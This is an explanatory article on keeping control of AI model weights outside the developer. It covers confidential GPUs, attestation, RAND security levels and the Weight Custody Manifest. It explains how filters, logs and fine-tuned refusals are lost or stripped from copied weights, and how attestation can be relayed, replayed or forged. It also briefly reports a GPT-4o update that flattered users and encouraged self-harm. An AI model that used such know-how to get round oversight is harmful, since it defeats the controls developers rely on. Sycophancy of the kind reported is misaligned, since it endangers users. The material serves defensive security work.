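# Technical schemes for keeping control of AI model weights after they leave the developer

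## What a developer loses control of when model weights are copied

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. A language model produces its answers by combining the user's text with these numbers in an order called the architecture. Anyone who has the weights, the architecture and suitable computers can run the model. Most developers of the strongest models keep the weights on machines they control and let the public send requests over the internet. Others publish the weights for anyone to download (open-weight models) or install them on the premises of a customer such as a bank or a defence ministry. A thief may also steal them. In these last three cases, another party gains custody of the weights, meaning physical or administrative control of machines on which it can read them. Engineers have proposed many technical schemes to preserve part of the developer's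 control after that point, from processors that encrypt their own memory to training methods that make a stolen or published model harder to misuse.

The weights attract this attention because they hold the results of expensive training in one object. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or fragments of words). A thief who takes the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. Research know-how, by contrast, is spread across source code, documents and people's heads, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out, so it can't be secured as a single file.

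A model's weights are easy to copy. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, states that the largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. At two bytes each, a trillion parameters take up two terabytes, which fit on one disk and can be sent over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in under half an hour. The copy is identical to the original, so it works just as well, and the owner may not notice the copying because the original stays in place.

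The developer also cannot recall a copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it hosted itself. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. OpenAI gave up that option when it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. People download the model more than three million times a month, and no method reliably stops existing copies from running or spreading. Legal takedown requests are a partial remedy. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, noted that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can receive such requests.

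### A request to a hosted model, and to a copy

Suppose someone with an account at a hosted service asks the model for a program that steals passwords. The service first checks the account, which it may have tied to a verified identity or already banned, and counts the request against a rate limit, a cap on use over a set period. An input filter, often a smaller AI model, then examines the text and may block it. If the request gets through, the main model will probably refuse, because its developer trained it to refuse such requests. An output filter then examines the reply. The service logs the exchange, and anyone monitoring the logs can spot patterns across requests that look harmless individually. If someone finds a wording that gets past these safeguards, the developer can update the filters, revoke access or, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*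 (Zhang, 2026) notes, shut the system down entirely.

Now the same person loads a copy of the weights on a private machine and types the same request. There is no account to check or ban, and nothing counts the requests. The filters are separate programs that a developer can publish alongside the weights, but Casper and colleagues call them trivial to disable. Any log sits on the user's own disk. Updates reach only those who choose to install them, and the developer has no command to shut the model down. These safeguards are all deployer controls, meaning that whoever runs the model applies them, and the person running it is now the user they were supposed to restrain.

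The model's trained refusals are stored in its weights, so they are copied too, but fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, can remove them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted in an update that researchers had used fewer than 100 examples to undo even techniques designed to resist such removal. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) stresses that whoever alters a copy can pass it on, so one person's work may remove the refusals for many others. Developers who publish weights therefore have to test the model before release. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might, for biological, chemical and cyber misuse, and concluded that the altered versions stayed below its "High" capability threshold.

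A developer can lose these controls without publishing anything. In April 2026 Anthropic told a US appeals court that once the Pentagon had deployed Claude, the company had no visibility into it, no technical means of controlling it and no "kill switch" (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings*). But the Pentagon had argued in a filing that the company could disable the technology or alter its behaviour before or during military operations (quoted in Engadget, *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*).

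A developer can shape a model before delivering it, but what it can do afterwards depends on who has physical possession of the machines and whether any part of the installation still needs the developer's permission to run. The case is also a warning that a customer may see any control the developer keeps as a threat.

### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Encryption at rest protects weights on a disk, and encryption in transit protects them on a network. Both are routine: someone who steals the disk or taps the cable gets scrambled data that are useless without the key. Encryption in use would protect the weights while a processor computes with them, and this is much harder. One layer of a typical model takes a list of numbers *x* and computes

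*y* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*),

where *W* is a table of weights, *b* a list of further weights and *f* a simple fixed function. The processor has to multiply *x* by the actual values in *W*. Ordinary encryption destroys the arithmetic relations between numbers, so multiplying by an encrypted *W* would give noise. Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods that permits arithmetic on encrypted data, avoids the problem in principle, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed that inference (the running of a trained model) demands. The weights must therefore lie in plaintext, that is, unencrypted, somewhere in the machine whenever the model answers. On an ordinary computer the administrator can read them there.

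A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's operating system and administrator cannot read through software. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that a memory encryption engine encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. Computing inside a TEE is called confidential computing. For AI, the protected area must include both the main processor and the accelerator, the separate chip that does most of the arithmetic, as it does with NVIDIA's confidential GPUs.

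An enclave is of little use to a developer who cannot tell what is running inside it. Suppose a developer wants to run its model on a hospital's server without giving the hospital the weights. It writes a small program that only loads the weights and answers questions. It then computes the program's measurement, a cryptographic hash that changes completely if a single character of the program changes. The hospital receives the weights in encrypted form, without the key. When the server starts the program inside its TEE, the hardware measures what it has loaded and signs a report of the result with an attestation key, a secret held in the chip. The signed report is called an attestation. The developer checks the signature and compares the measurement with its own. If both checks pass, it sends the decryption key in a form that only the enclave can open. If an administrator adds code to save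 the weights to disk, the measurements won't match and the developer won't send the key.

Attestation has two obvious weaknesses. It identifies a program but does not establish that the program is secure, so an approved program passes the check even if it has a flaw. Also, anyone who extracts the attestation key can sign a convincing report about an enclave that does not exist.

### Four attackers

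How well such a scheme works depends on who attacks it. Its threat model states which attackers and abilities the scheme should withstand and which are out of scope. Four kinds of attacker cover most cases.

A remote thief breaks in over the network by using stolen passwords, deceiving employees or exploiting unpatched software. Encrypted storage and strict access rules stop many such thieves, and an enclave helps against one who has already taken over the operating system.

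A dishonest cloud operator already has the administrative control that a remote thief would have to gain. Confidential computing is designed to defend against this attacker. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the adversary controls everything outside the enclave, including the host machine, the network and the storage. The operator may instead go after the decryption key. If the developer keeps it in the cloud company's own key service, anyone who controls that service, or the developer's account on it, can rewrite the access policy and decrypt the weights without attacking the enclave.

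A customer who owns the machine has unlimited time alone with the hardware, and can open the case and attach instruments to the memory without being questioned by a guard or colleague. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) observe in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from a cross-industry task force, that the threat models of commercial AI accelerators exclude physical attacks. The customer is also entitled to query the model, and could train a new model on its answers. An enclave that hides only the weights does not prevent this technique, known as distillation.

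A state with a laboratory also has equipment for taking chips apart, a stock of undisclosed software flaws and the ability to tamper with the supply chain. Thiergart and colleagues estimate that the most serious operations have the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Such an attacker may not need to break into a finished chip, because it may have altered the chip during manufacture.

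### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study sorted attacks by the resources behind them and defined a security level (SL) for each category. It drew on interviews with officials, security specialists and staff of AI companies. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attack that the system should probably thwart | Some of the measures for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Best-effort encryption, access logs |
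| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, keys in a key management system, encryption in transit |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Access only through interfaces that hinder copying, limits on queries |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Confidential computing, isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data |
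| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or special hardware that never releases the weights |

SL4 introduces confidential computing, but enabling an enclave is not enough to meet its conditions. The TEE must include protection against physical attack. A key generated and stored only inside the TEE must encrypt the weights. The TEE may run only signed code that auditors have examined in advance, and this code may output only the model's response. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs lacked the required physical protection, and the draft by Thiergart and colleagues suggests that it still lacked it in March 2026. SL4 also limits outgoing data in case software defences fail. RAND proposed, as a rough figure, that the data leaving over all connections combined should not exceed 5 per cent of the size of the weights per year.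 At that rate, a thief would need twenty years to take a full copy.

For SL5, RAND described a device modelled on the hardware security modules that guard cryptographic keys. The weights themselves, not just their decryption key, would exist only inside the device's tamper-proof enclosure. The device would perform only inference and a restricted form of fine-tuning, and its hardware would enforce those limits. RAND expected every SL5 model in production to run on such devices, including models on customers' premises, but knew of no existing device of this kind and judged SL5 unattainable at the time. The task force behind the 2026 draft wants to make SL5 attainable by 2028 or 2029.

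These upper levels rest on judgements that RAND's experts disputed. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The scale also ranks attackers by their resources and barely accounts for the access they start with. A customer with a modest budget ranks low on it but already has the machine, which a much stronger outsider would have difficulty reaching.

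### Prevention, tracing and limits on a free copy

The schemes for keeping control have three different aims, and evidence that a scheme achieves one is little evidence that it achieves another. One aim is to prevent unauthorized use. Enclaves, key release to approved software, models split between protected and unprotected hardware, and models locked to a chip all have this aim. If they work, the person with custody of the machine never holds a usable copy. But each tends to fail completely. If a thief gets the full weights in plaintext, they have an ordinary copy that the enclave can no longer control.

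After model weights have been copied, a fingerprint can help the owner trace them. It is a secret or intrinsic feature that identifies a model or its descendants, and developers have reason to want one because models have leaked before. A fingerprint does not stop anyone from running the copy. Its value depends on whether the owner can examine the suspect model and whether a court, a hosting company or a business partner will act on the result. A company that sells access to a stolen model therefore has much more reason to worry about fingerprints than an intelligence agency that runs the model in a closed building.

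The remaining aim is to limit what a copy outside the developer's control can do, by training the model to work only in an authorized domain or to resist harmful fine-tuning. These safeguards are in the weights, which an attacker can change and test, starting again from a fresh copy as often as money and patience allow. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so practical defences can at best make this sufficiently difficult. Such schemes should therefore be judged by how much data, computing time and skill an attacker needs to undo them, and how much of the model's ability is left afterwards.

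## Encrypting weights to a confidential GPU, as in on-premises Gemini

Google normally runs Gemini, its main family of AI models, in its own data centres. In 2025 it also began offering Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud software for servers on a customer's premises. Organisations with sensitive data, such as defence ministries and banks, can run it there without an internet connection. This puts Gemini's weights, which are some of Google's most valuable files, on a machine that another organisation controls. Google relies on the confidential computing features of NVIDIA's GPUs to stop that organisation from reading the weights.

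NVIDIA sold the first commercial GPUs with such features, starting with the H100 in its Hopper generation and then the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. It also publishes a reference architecture for developers who want to sell models this way. The architecture follows the steps of the earlier hospital example, with a key-release service that checks the attestation and provides the decryption key. The developer does not see the prompts or the answers. Like Google, Dell and SpaceXAI use this technology to protect model weights on customers' premises, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*.

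### From encrypted file to generated token

NVIDIA has published few detailed specifications, and most of the software is closed-source. Much of the public knowledge about the design comes from researchers at IBM and the Ohio State University. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the design from patents, talks, forum posts and experiments on H100s. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) presented the study at MLSys, a machine learning systems conference, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*.

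The developer first encrypts the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the common method, envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the weights and a second key, held in a key management service, encrypts the first key. The encrypted weights can then be stored on any disk, including the customer's.

On the customer's server, the main processor starts a confidential virtual machine, a virtual computer with its own operating system that runs inside the processor's TEE. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts each confidential machine's memory with a separate temporary key. The hypervisor, the program that creates and manages virtual machines, can still stop the machine but cannot read its memory.

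The GPU uses secure boot to establish that its firmware, the low-level software that operates the chip, is genuine. In secure boot, each component checks the next before starting it. A small processor on the GPU, the Foundation Security Processor, checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware of the GPU System Processor, which manages the chip. The GPU System Processor then starts SEC2, a dedicated security processor. This process keeps out firmware that NVIDIA has not signed, but old versions with known flaws are also validly signed.

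Attestation is meant to catch such versions. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into the GPU. The GPU derives its attestation key from measurements taken at startup and certifies it with the identity key, which links back to NVIDIA's root certificate through a chain of five certificates. Software in the confidential virtual machine checks the chain and asks NVIDIA's servers whether any certificate has been revoked. It then compares the 64 measurements of the GPU's firmware and settings in a signed report with the values NVIDIA publishes for approved versions, and the check fails if any of them differ.

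The virtual machine and the GPU also need shared secrets, because the cable between them, the PCIe bus, runs through territory that the customer controls. They agree on them through SPDM, an industry protocol for authenticating devices and setting up encrypted sessions. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, the company's white paper on the design, the session uses a Diffie–Hellman key exchange. In its simplest form, both sides know a public number *g*. The driver in the virtual machine picks a secret *a* and sends *g*<sup>*a*</sup>, while the GPU picks a secret *b* and sends *g*<sup>*b*</sup>. Each can now compute

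(*g*<sup>*b*</sup>)<sup>*a*</sup> = (*g*<sup>*a*</sup>)<sup>*b*</sup> = *g*<sup>*ab*</sup>,

with the arithmetic done modulo a large prime. Someone recording the bus sees *g*<sup>*a*</sup> and *g*<sup>*b*</sup> but has no practical way to calculate *g*<sup>*ab*</sup>. From the shared secret, the H100 and the driver derive 44 keys. Twelve protect messages to and from the management and security processors. The other 32 belong to eight copy engines, the units that move data in and out of the GPU. Each engine has separate keys for the two directions of travel and for two levels of software privilege.

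Once the key-release service accepts the attestations of the virtual machine and the GPU, it releases the key for the weights to the virtual machine, which decrypts the file in its private memory. The GPU can't access that memory, so the weights pass through a bounce buffer, which is ordinary memory that the virtual machine, the GPU and the customer's administrator can all read. The virtual machine encrypts each block of weights with a session key before putting it in the buffer. A copy engine then fetches the block, decrypts it and stores it in the compute protected region, which can take up about 90 per cent of the GPU's memory. A hardware firewall blocks direct access to this region from outside.

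The encryption method, AES-GCM, combines the key with a 96-bit number that changes for every message, so two identical blocks look different in the buffer. Each message also carries an authentication tag computed with the key. The GPU rejects a block if its tag doesn't match, which happens when an administrator changes one bit of the encrypted weights or someone resends an old message.

Once loaded, the weights stay in GPU memory. The virtual machine receives a user's prompt and sends the inputs and a series of commands to the GPU over the same encrypted route. The GPU computes the next token and returns it through the bounce buffer, and the cycle repeats for each following token.

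A large model needs several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between chips. Blackwell GPUs encrypt this traffic, but Hopper's eight-GPU mode sends it unencrypted inside the customer's machine. NVIDIA states that it removed NVLink encryption from that mode to improve performance.

| Place | State of the data | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Disk | Encrypted | Key held by the key-release service |
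| Memory of the confidential virtual machine | Encrypted outside the processor chip | The processor's memory encryption |
| Bounce buffer and PCIe bus | Encrypted | Session keys |
| NVLink | Encrypted on Blackwell, readable in Hopper's eight-GPU mode | Session keys on Blackwell, physical access control on Hopper |
| GPU memory | Plaintext | Firewall and the chip package |

### Why the GPU's memory is left unencrypted

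Of the components in the table, the GPU's memory has the weakest protection against an attacker with a laboratory, because NVIDIA does not encrypt it while the chip is running. It is, however, harder to reach than the main processor's memory, which sits on removable modules, so someone can put a probe between module and socket. The GPU's high-bandwidth memory is sealed in the same package as its computing cores, and to read it directly, an attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside without destroying the chip. Gu and colleagues explain that the threat model excludes this attack as highly impractical, so NVIDIA relies on access control instead of encryption.

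Sources conflict on whether weights remain encrypted in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that they do, but they measured speed and did not audit any security property. Gu and colleagues examined the protection mechanisms themselves, though on the older H100. A developer planning for a strong attacker should assume that the weights are in plaintext in GPU memory.

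NVIDIA's documents also differ on which physical attacks the design covers. Nertney and Mandakolathur include "basic physical attacks" in the threat model, such as devices that intercept traffic on the PCIe bus or the main memory, and exclude "sophisticated" ones. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of the newer guidance for deploying proprietary models, lists physical attack without qualification as outside the design's coverage, along with side channels, which leak secrets through effects such as timing. The difference matters most on a customer's premises, where the attacker may own the machine. Researchers have since forged attestations by physically attacking the main processor's memory, as a later section describes.

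### What the IBM and Ohio State study found

Gu and colleagues tested whether the H100 protects everything that crosses the boundary. They modified NVIDIA's driver modules in the operating system kernel, the only open-source part of its software, to record messages to the GPU. They also loaded an altered version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, to see when NVIDIA's closed-source software called it and with which keys.

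Researchers tested the firewall around the GPU's control registers, small storage locations through which software configures the chip. Their program read the whole 16-megabyte register space in four-byte steps, about 4.2 million reads, on two H100s. With confidential mode off, 7.94 per cent of the reads returned a value other than zero or an error code; with it on, 99.78 per cent returned zero and 1,042 locations still returned such a value. NVIDIA has not documented what most registers do, so the researchers could not tell whether the remaining ones are harmless, and they asked the company to explain them.

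They then followed six data paths: commands to the management processor, memory transfers to and from that processor, reports of memory faults, the automatic movement of data between CPU and GPU memory, the wiping of freed memory, and CUDA, the NVIDIA software through which AI programs use the GPU. Message contents were generally encrypted or signed, but the surrounding information often was not.

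The clearest weakness was in how the driver sends commands to the management processor. It encrypts each command but leaves the queue's addresses, counters and headers readable in shared memory. An attacker who controls the host can locate these records and infer the type of some commands with high accuracy. The attacker can also alter the queue's position markers, which could cause the GPU to skip, repeat or reorder commands. Gu and colleagues conclude that this may partly undermine the integrity of execution, but they did not show that it changes a model's answers or exposes its weights.

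An observer of the shared memory could also estimate the size of a transfer from its timing, without decrypting it. Across 4,394 transfers during the life of one virtual machine, blocks of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than blocks of 8 to 256 bytes. The researchers recommended constant-time operations or added random delays.

They found another gap in memory wiping. The SEC2 processor can decrypt messages but cannot encrypt them, so the signals it sends the driver when a task finishes are unprotected. A hostile host could tamper with these signals, but it could not forge the wiping commands, because the driver signs them and SEC2 checks the signature. Earlier drivers reused a general signing key for wiping, but NVIDIA had already switched to a dedicated key in newer ones.

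This is fairly reassuring for a developer worried about theft. The study did not recover any weights, and the leaks concern the GPU's activity more than the data it processes. But the evidence is weakest for the path that carries the weights. CUDA moves them to the GPU, and its most important steps take place in closed software. The researchers saw CUDA fetch the expected encryption keys but had to infer much of what it did with them. Asad and Grunseid counted 17,505 decryption calls covering 8.44 gibibytes while moving 8.25 gibibytes from a B200 GPU to the main processor. This provides some support, since it is about what one would expect if the software encrypted all of the bulk data.

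Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team. Their paper does not mention a reply, and several of its points about the closed components are speculation. NVIDIA's patents and one of its talks name different processors on the GPU as the source of the attestation report. An outside developer therefore has to trust parts of the design that no independent researcher has been able to inspect.

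A planned change would remove the bounce buffer. Newer industry standards allow a GPU to join the confidential virtual machine's trusted area and read its private memory directly over an encrypted PCIe link. Software would no longer have to decide which data to encrypt, the step where several of the gaps arose. NVIDIA's white paper presents this as an option for Blackwell with compatible processors. According to Gu and colleagues, however, NVIDIA's driver still supported only the bounce-buffer method on both generations, and initial support for link encryption reached the Linux kernel in February 2026.

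### The cost in speed

Developers and customers will be reluctant to use the protection if it makes the model much slower. NVIDIA advertises up to 98 per cent of the performance of an unprotected system. The most detailed measurements come from Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing vendor with a commercial interest in reporting a small slowdown. Their comparison is easier to trust because they ran each workload on the same server, with the same eight B200s, disks and model files, and changed only the GPUs' confidential mode and the virtual machine's TDX protection.

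| Workload | Cost of confidential computing |
|---|---|
| One GPU, unmodified serving software | 34–39% less throughput |
| One GPU, modified serving software | Under 1% in the main test, 6.5% in the worst case |
| Four GPUs, 2,048-token answers | 1.5% less throughput |
| Eight GPUs, 2,048-token answers | 2.8–3.6% less throughput |
| Eight GPUs, 256-token answers | 14.4% less throughput |
| Eight-GPU training, 16-bit dense model | 13% more time per step |
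| Eight-GPU training, mixture-of-experts model | 11% more time per step |
| Eight-GPU training, 8-bit dense model | 24% more time per step |

The paper's headline figure of 1 to 3 per cent for inference therefore applies to a well-configured system that produces fairly long answers. Its range of 10 to 13 per cent for training excludes the 8-bit run, and the paper recommends 16-bit numbers for confidential training.

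The GPU's arithmetic itself hardly slows down, because the cores work on plaintext. The cost arises where data or commands cross a boundary. Sending one command to the GPU took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, a difference of about 12 microseconds. If the software sends *n* separate commands for each step of text generation, the added time is roughly

*n* × 12 microseconds.

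In one test, a nine-billion-parameter model produced 1,772 tokens per second without protection and 1,179 with it. Protection added 2.28 milliseconds per step, close to what the formula gives for the roughly 185 commands the software sent. A CUDA graph reduces this delay by recording a sequence of commands that the software can submit together. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long when the program sent the commands separately, but 1.04 times as long when it recorded the whole step as one graph. Protection added about 20 microseconds per separate command in that test, so the formula's 12 microseconds is better treated as a minimum, as the authors also advise.

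The losses of 34 to 39 per cent had a related cause. Serving software normally copies each new token back to the main processor while the GPU works on the next step. Confidential mode makes the program wait for the copy to finish, so the GPU sits idle. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker thread, which almost eliminated the loss. As of June 2026, popular serving programs did not include this change by default, so a customer who switches on confidential mode may still lose 34 to 39 per cent.

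With several GPUs, encrypting NVLink traffic causes a slowdown that software cannot remove. Encryption reduced the speed of collective operations, in which all the GPUs combine their results, by about 10 per cent. Reading a prompt involves a large exchange of this kind and generating each token involves a small one, so a longer answer spreads the delay from the prompt over more tokens.

Loading the model is also slower. Transfers to the GPU ran at between 3.5 and about 10 gigabytes per second in different tests, against 51.6 without protection, so filling the 183 gigabytes of usable memory on a B200 takes between 18 and 52 seconds instead of about four. This matters little for a server that runs for weeks, but the limit on model size may matter more. Eight B200s hold about 1.46 terabytes, which is too little for a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter but enough at one byte.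 A model can be spread over several servers, but confidential mode blocks the usual direct transfers between GPUs in different machines, so the data has to go through the main processors. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this reduces performance.

### Gemini in someone else's building

On Google Distributed Cloud, the customer has physical possession of the servers. Cirrascale, an American cloud company, offers Gemini on the same platform as an appliance, a ready-made private server, and Google does not have custody of that machine either.

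If the enclave is secure, the customer can use the model but cannot read or copy its weights. Google gives up much of its other control over the model. In NVIDIA's reference architecture, the customer decides which inputs enter, where the outputs go and what anyone may log. On a disconnected machine, Google also can't monitor use, ban users or update the model quickly, as it could with a hosted service.

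An enclave can keep some deployer controls in force that an ordinary copy of the weights would lose. If the developer builds its input and output filters into the confidential virtual machine, the filters become part of the measured software, and a customer who deletes them will not get the key to decrypt the weights. This works for filters that can run without outside support. It does not replace human review, and a filter that is not updated will miss wordings discovered after it was built.

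The disconnected setting also makes it harder to control the key. Without a network connection, Google cannot approve each start of the machine, so a service on the site has to supply the key, or someone has to bring it. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* uses products from the security company Fortanix for attestation and key management, which Fortanix sells both as an online service and for installation on the premises. The second option suits an isolated site but puts the key service within the customer's reach. NVIDIA lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats that confidential computing does not address. If the customer's staff fill that role, the secrecy of Gemini's weights depends on how well the key service is protected against them.

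The model on Cirrascale's appliance is said to vanish when the power goes off. NVIDIA's design supports this claim for the running copy, because the plaintext weights exist only in memory that needs power. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that the session keys also disappear when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets. Memory chips can retain data briefly after losing power, which thieves exploit in cold-boot attacks. But the main processor's memory holds only encrypted data, and the GPU wipes its own memory after a reset before anyone can read it over the bus.

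However, an encrypted copy on a disk would survive the power cut. When the power returns, the machine can go through attestation again, obtain the key and reload the model. Cutting the power therefore protects against someone who steals the server without access to the key service, but it does not let Google withdraw the model from a customer who still has that access. To do that, Google would need to control the release of the key, perhaps by letting a permission expire.

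### Threats that the hardware does not remove

In June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic published a reference design for confidential inference on any suitable hardware. It differs from NVIDIA's mainly in putting less software inside the protected area. Its enclave runs only a small loading program, which communicates with the host through a single narrow channel. NVIDIA's design protects a whole virtual machine, so a flaw in the machine's operating system or in any service running on it may expose the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note this larger attack surface and advise developers to start from an empty software image and add only what the model needs.

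They also describe an arrangement that would expose the weights in fewer places. In NVIDIA's scheme, the virtual machine decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the GPU, so both need an enclave. In the alternative, only the accelerator can obtain the key, and the main processor passes on data it cannot decrypt. Breaking Intel's or AMD's enclave would then not be enough to reveal the weights. This arrangement would require the accelerator to produce an attestation that the key service accepts directly.

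Their list of threats separates systemic risks, which come with the hardware and software the developer buys, from introduced risks, which the developer creates in building its own system. The weaknesses Gu and colleagues found are systemic, as are undiscovered processor flaws and malicious parts added in the supply chain. The developer can do little about systemic risks except install updates promptly and, for the most dangerous models, employ people to look for flaws before an attacker finds them.

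Introduced risks, which come from how the enclave software is written, built and configured, may give attackers an easier way in. The customer controls all traffic to the enclave and can send it malformed files or network messages. A bug in the code that reads them could let the customer run commands inside the enclave, where the weights are already decrypted. The developer might also fail to disable a debugging mode that lets outsiders inspect the enclave's memory. Or an attacker might break into the computer that builds the enclave software and insert code that leaks the weights. The developer would then approve the measurement of the altered program, so attestation would not detect the change.

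Pattern Labs and Anthropic's main defence against a compromised build is to let several parties check the software. The source code should be open to everyone with a stake in it, and the build should be reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the same code gets an identical file. This also protects the customer. NVIDIA acknowledges that its design does not defend against a malicious software image from the model provider. Such an image might, for example, send out a hospital's patient records. A reproducible build lets the hospital confirm that the program on its server matches the code it has examined. The weights can stay secret because the loading program does not contain them.

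Even a perfect enclave does not protect copies of the weights outside it. Plaintext weights exist on the developer's training servers before they are encrypted for delivery, unless the developer also trained the model in a protected environment. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying those copies after packaging, or training inside an enclave from the start. A customer or thief can also keep the encrypted file for years and wait for the key to leak or the encryption to fail. Changing the key for later deliveries does not protect the old file, which still opens with the old key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore advise against using one key for too many copies of a model.

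## The Weight Custody Manifest and key release to approved software

Once a developer has encrypted its weights, control of the model depends on who can get the decryption key. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, published the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), a draft open standard for deciding who gets the key. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that WCM is aimed at developers whose customers insist on running models on their own infrastructure. OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, said that "WCM protects the model from the customer." Such developers can write terms into a contract but have no technical means of enforcing them.

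The manifest is a file that identifies the weights, lists the measurements of the software approved to run them and specifies the evidence the hardware must supply. The developer, which WCM calls the builder, signs the file, as does the custodian, which runs the key-release service, or key broker.

The manifest has to identify the weights separately because an attestation usually doesn't cover them. Tinfoil, which offers enclaves for running AI models, says in its documentation that attestation covers the code and settings present when the enclave starts, but the program normally loads the weights from disk afterwards. Without a separate check, an approved program could load an altered model and still pass attestation.

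### From challenge to sealed key

Suppose a bank has the encrypted model and starts the serving software in a confidential virtual machine. The broker's operator has already pinned the manifest, meaning the broker accepts only that version. Siddique explains in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that valid signatures alone do not make a policy authoritative. Without pinning, the bank could write a manifest that approves its own software and sign it with its own keys. It could also present an old manifest that both parties signed but have since replaced.

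The serving software requests the key, and the broker replies with a challenge, a random number *n* that works only once. This prevents a replay attack, in which the bank records a good attestation, modifies the software and then sends the old attestation, because that attestation would contain the wrong number.

The software next generates a temporary pair of transport keys. Anyone may see the public key *p*, which encrypts messages, but the private key that decrypts them stays inside the enclave. The processor then signs a report that contains the software's measurement *m* and a hash *H* of the challenge and the public key. In simplified form, the report is

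Sign<sub>*a*</sub>(*m*, *H*(*n*, *p*)),

where *a* is the chip's attestation key.

Including the public key *p* in the report prevents a relay attack. The bank might run the approved software on one machine and a program that steals weights on another. The second program could request a challenge, pass it to the approved software and submit the resulting report as its own. The report would be genuine and fresh. But the broker will encrypt its reply with *p*, and the second program could not decrypt it because only the approved software holds the matching private key.

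A report from the main processor does not show that the GPU is safe. The bank could attach a GPU with confidential mode switched off, and the approved software might then send it the decrypted weights. If the manifest requires a GPU, the broker also requests the GPU's evidence. A different company may check this evidence. In the arrangement that Intel documents, Intel's service checks the processor and NVIDIA's service checks the GPU. WCM ties both sets of evidence to the same launch, which should stop the bank from combining one machine's processor report with another machine's GPU report.

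The broker now checks the evidence. It traces the certificates back to the chip manufacturers to detect reports from a software imitation of an enclave. It also checks for revoked certificates, since a genuine chip may have firmware with a known flaw. Finally, it looks for *m* in the manifest's list of accepted measurements, which will not include the measurement of modified software. If everything passes, the broker encrypts the weights' key with *p* and sends it across the bank's network, where the bank can intercept the message but cannot read it.

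Pattern Labs and Anthropic had already described a similar exchange in 2025, also with a temporary public key inside the attestation. WCM's main addition is a common format for the agreement that the broker enforces, so a builder doesn't need to invent a new format for each customer.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) studies a related scheme for services that pass prompts to AI models. It proves that data released after such a check reach only an enclave running the audited code, provided that the same source code always produces the same program, nobody can find two programs with the same hash or forge the operator's signature, and the hardware signs reports only for software it has loaded. The next section discusses attackers who break the last condition with a stolen attestation key.

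### Binding a filter and a logger to the key

The builder chooses which software to approve, so it can approve only software that contains deployer controls. Suppose it licenses a model to a chemical company. The approved image has four layers: an operating system, a serving program, an output filter that blocks instructions for making toxic agents, and a logger that records every exchange. As *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes, the machine hashes each layer as it loads it. One common way to combine the hashes is a chain,

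*m*<sub>*i*</sub> = *H*(*m*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, *L*<sub>*i*</sub>),

where *L*<sub>*i*</sub> is the *i*th layer. Each value depends on all the layers before it. The builder calculates the final value, *m*<sub>4</sub>, and puts it in the manifest.

An administrator at the chemical company wants unfiltered answers, so they delete the filter from the image and restart the machine. The first two values are unchanged, but the third layer is now the logger, so the chain ends in a value that is not in the manifest. The broker refuses the key, even though the chip is genuine, the challenge is fresh and the signatures are valid. Without the key, the unfiltered serving program cannot read the encrypted file. The administrator also cannot restore the filter and then remove it once the model is running, because the enclave's memory cannot be altered from outside.

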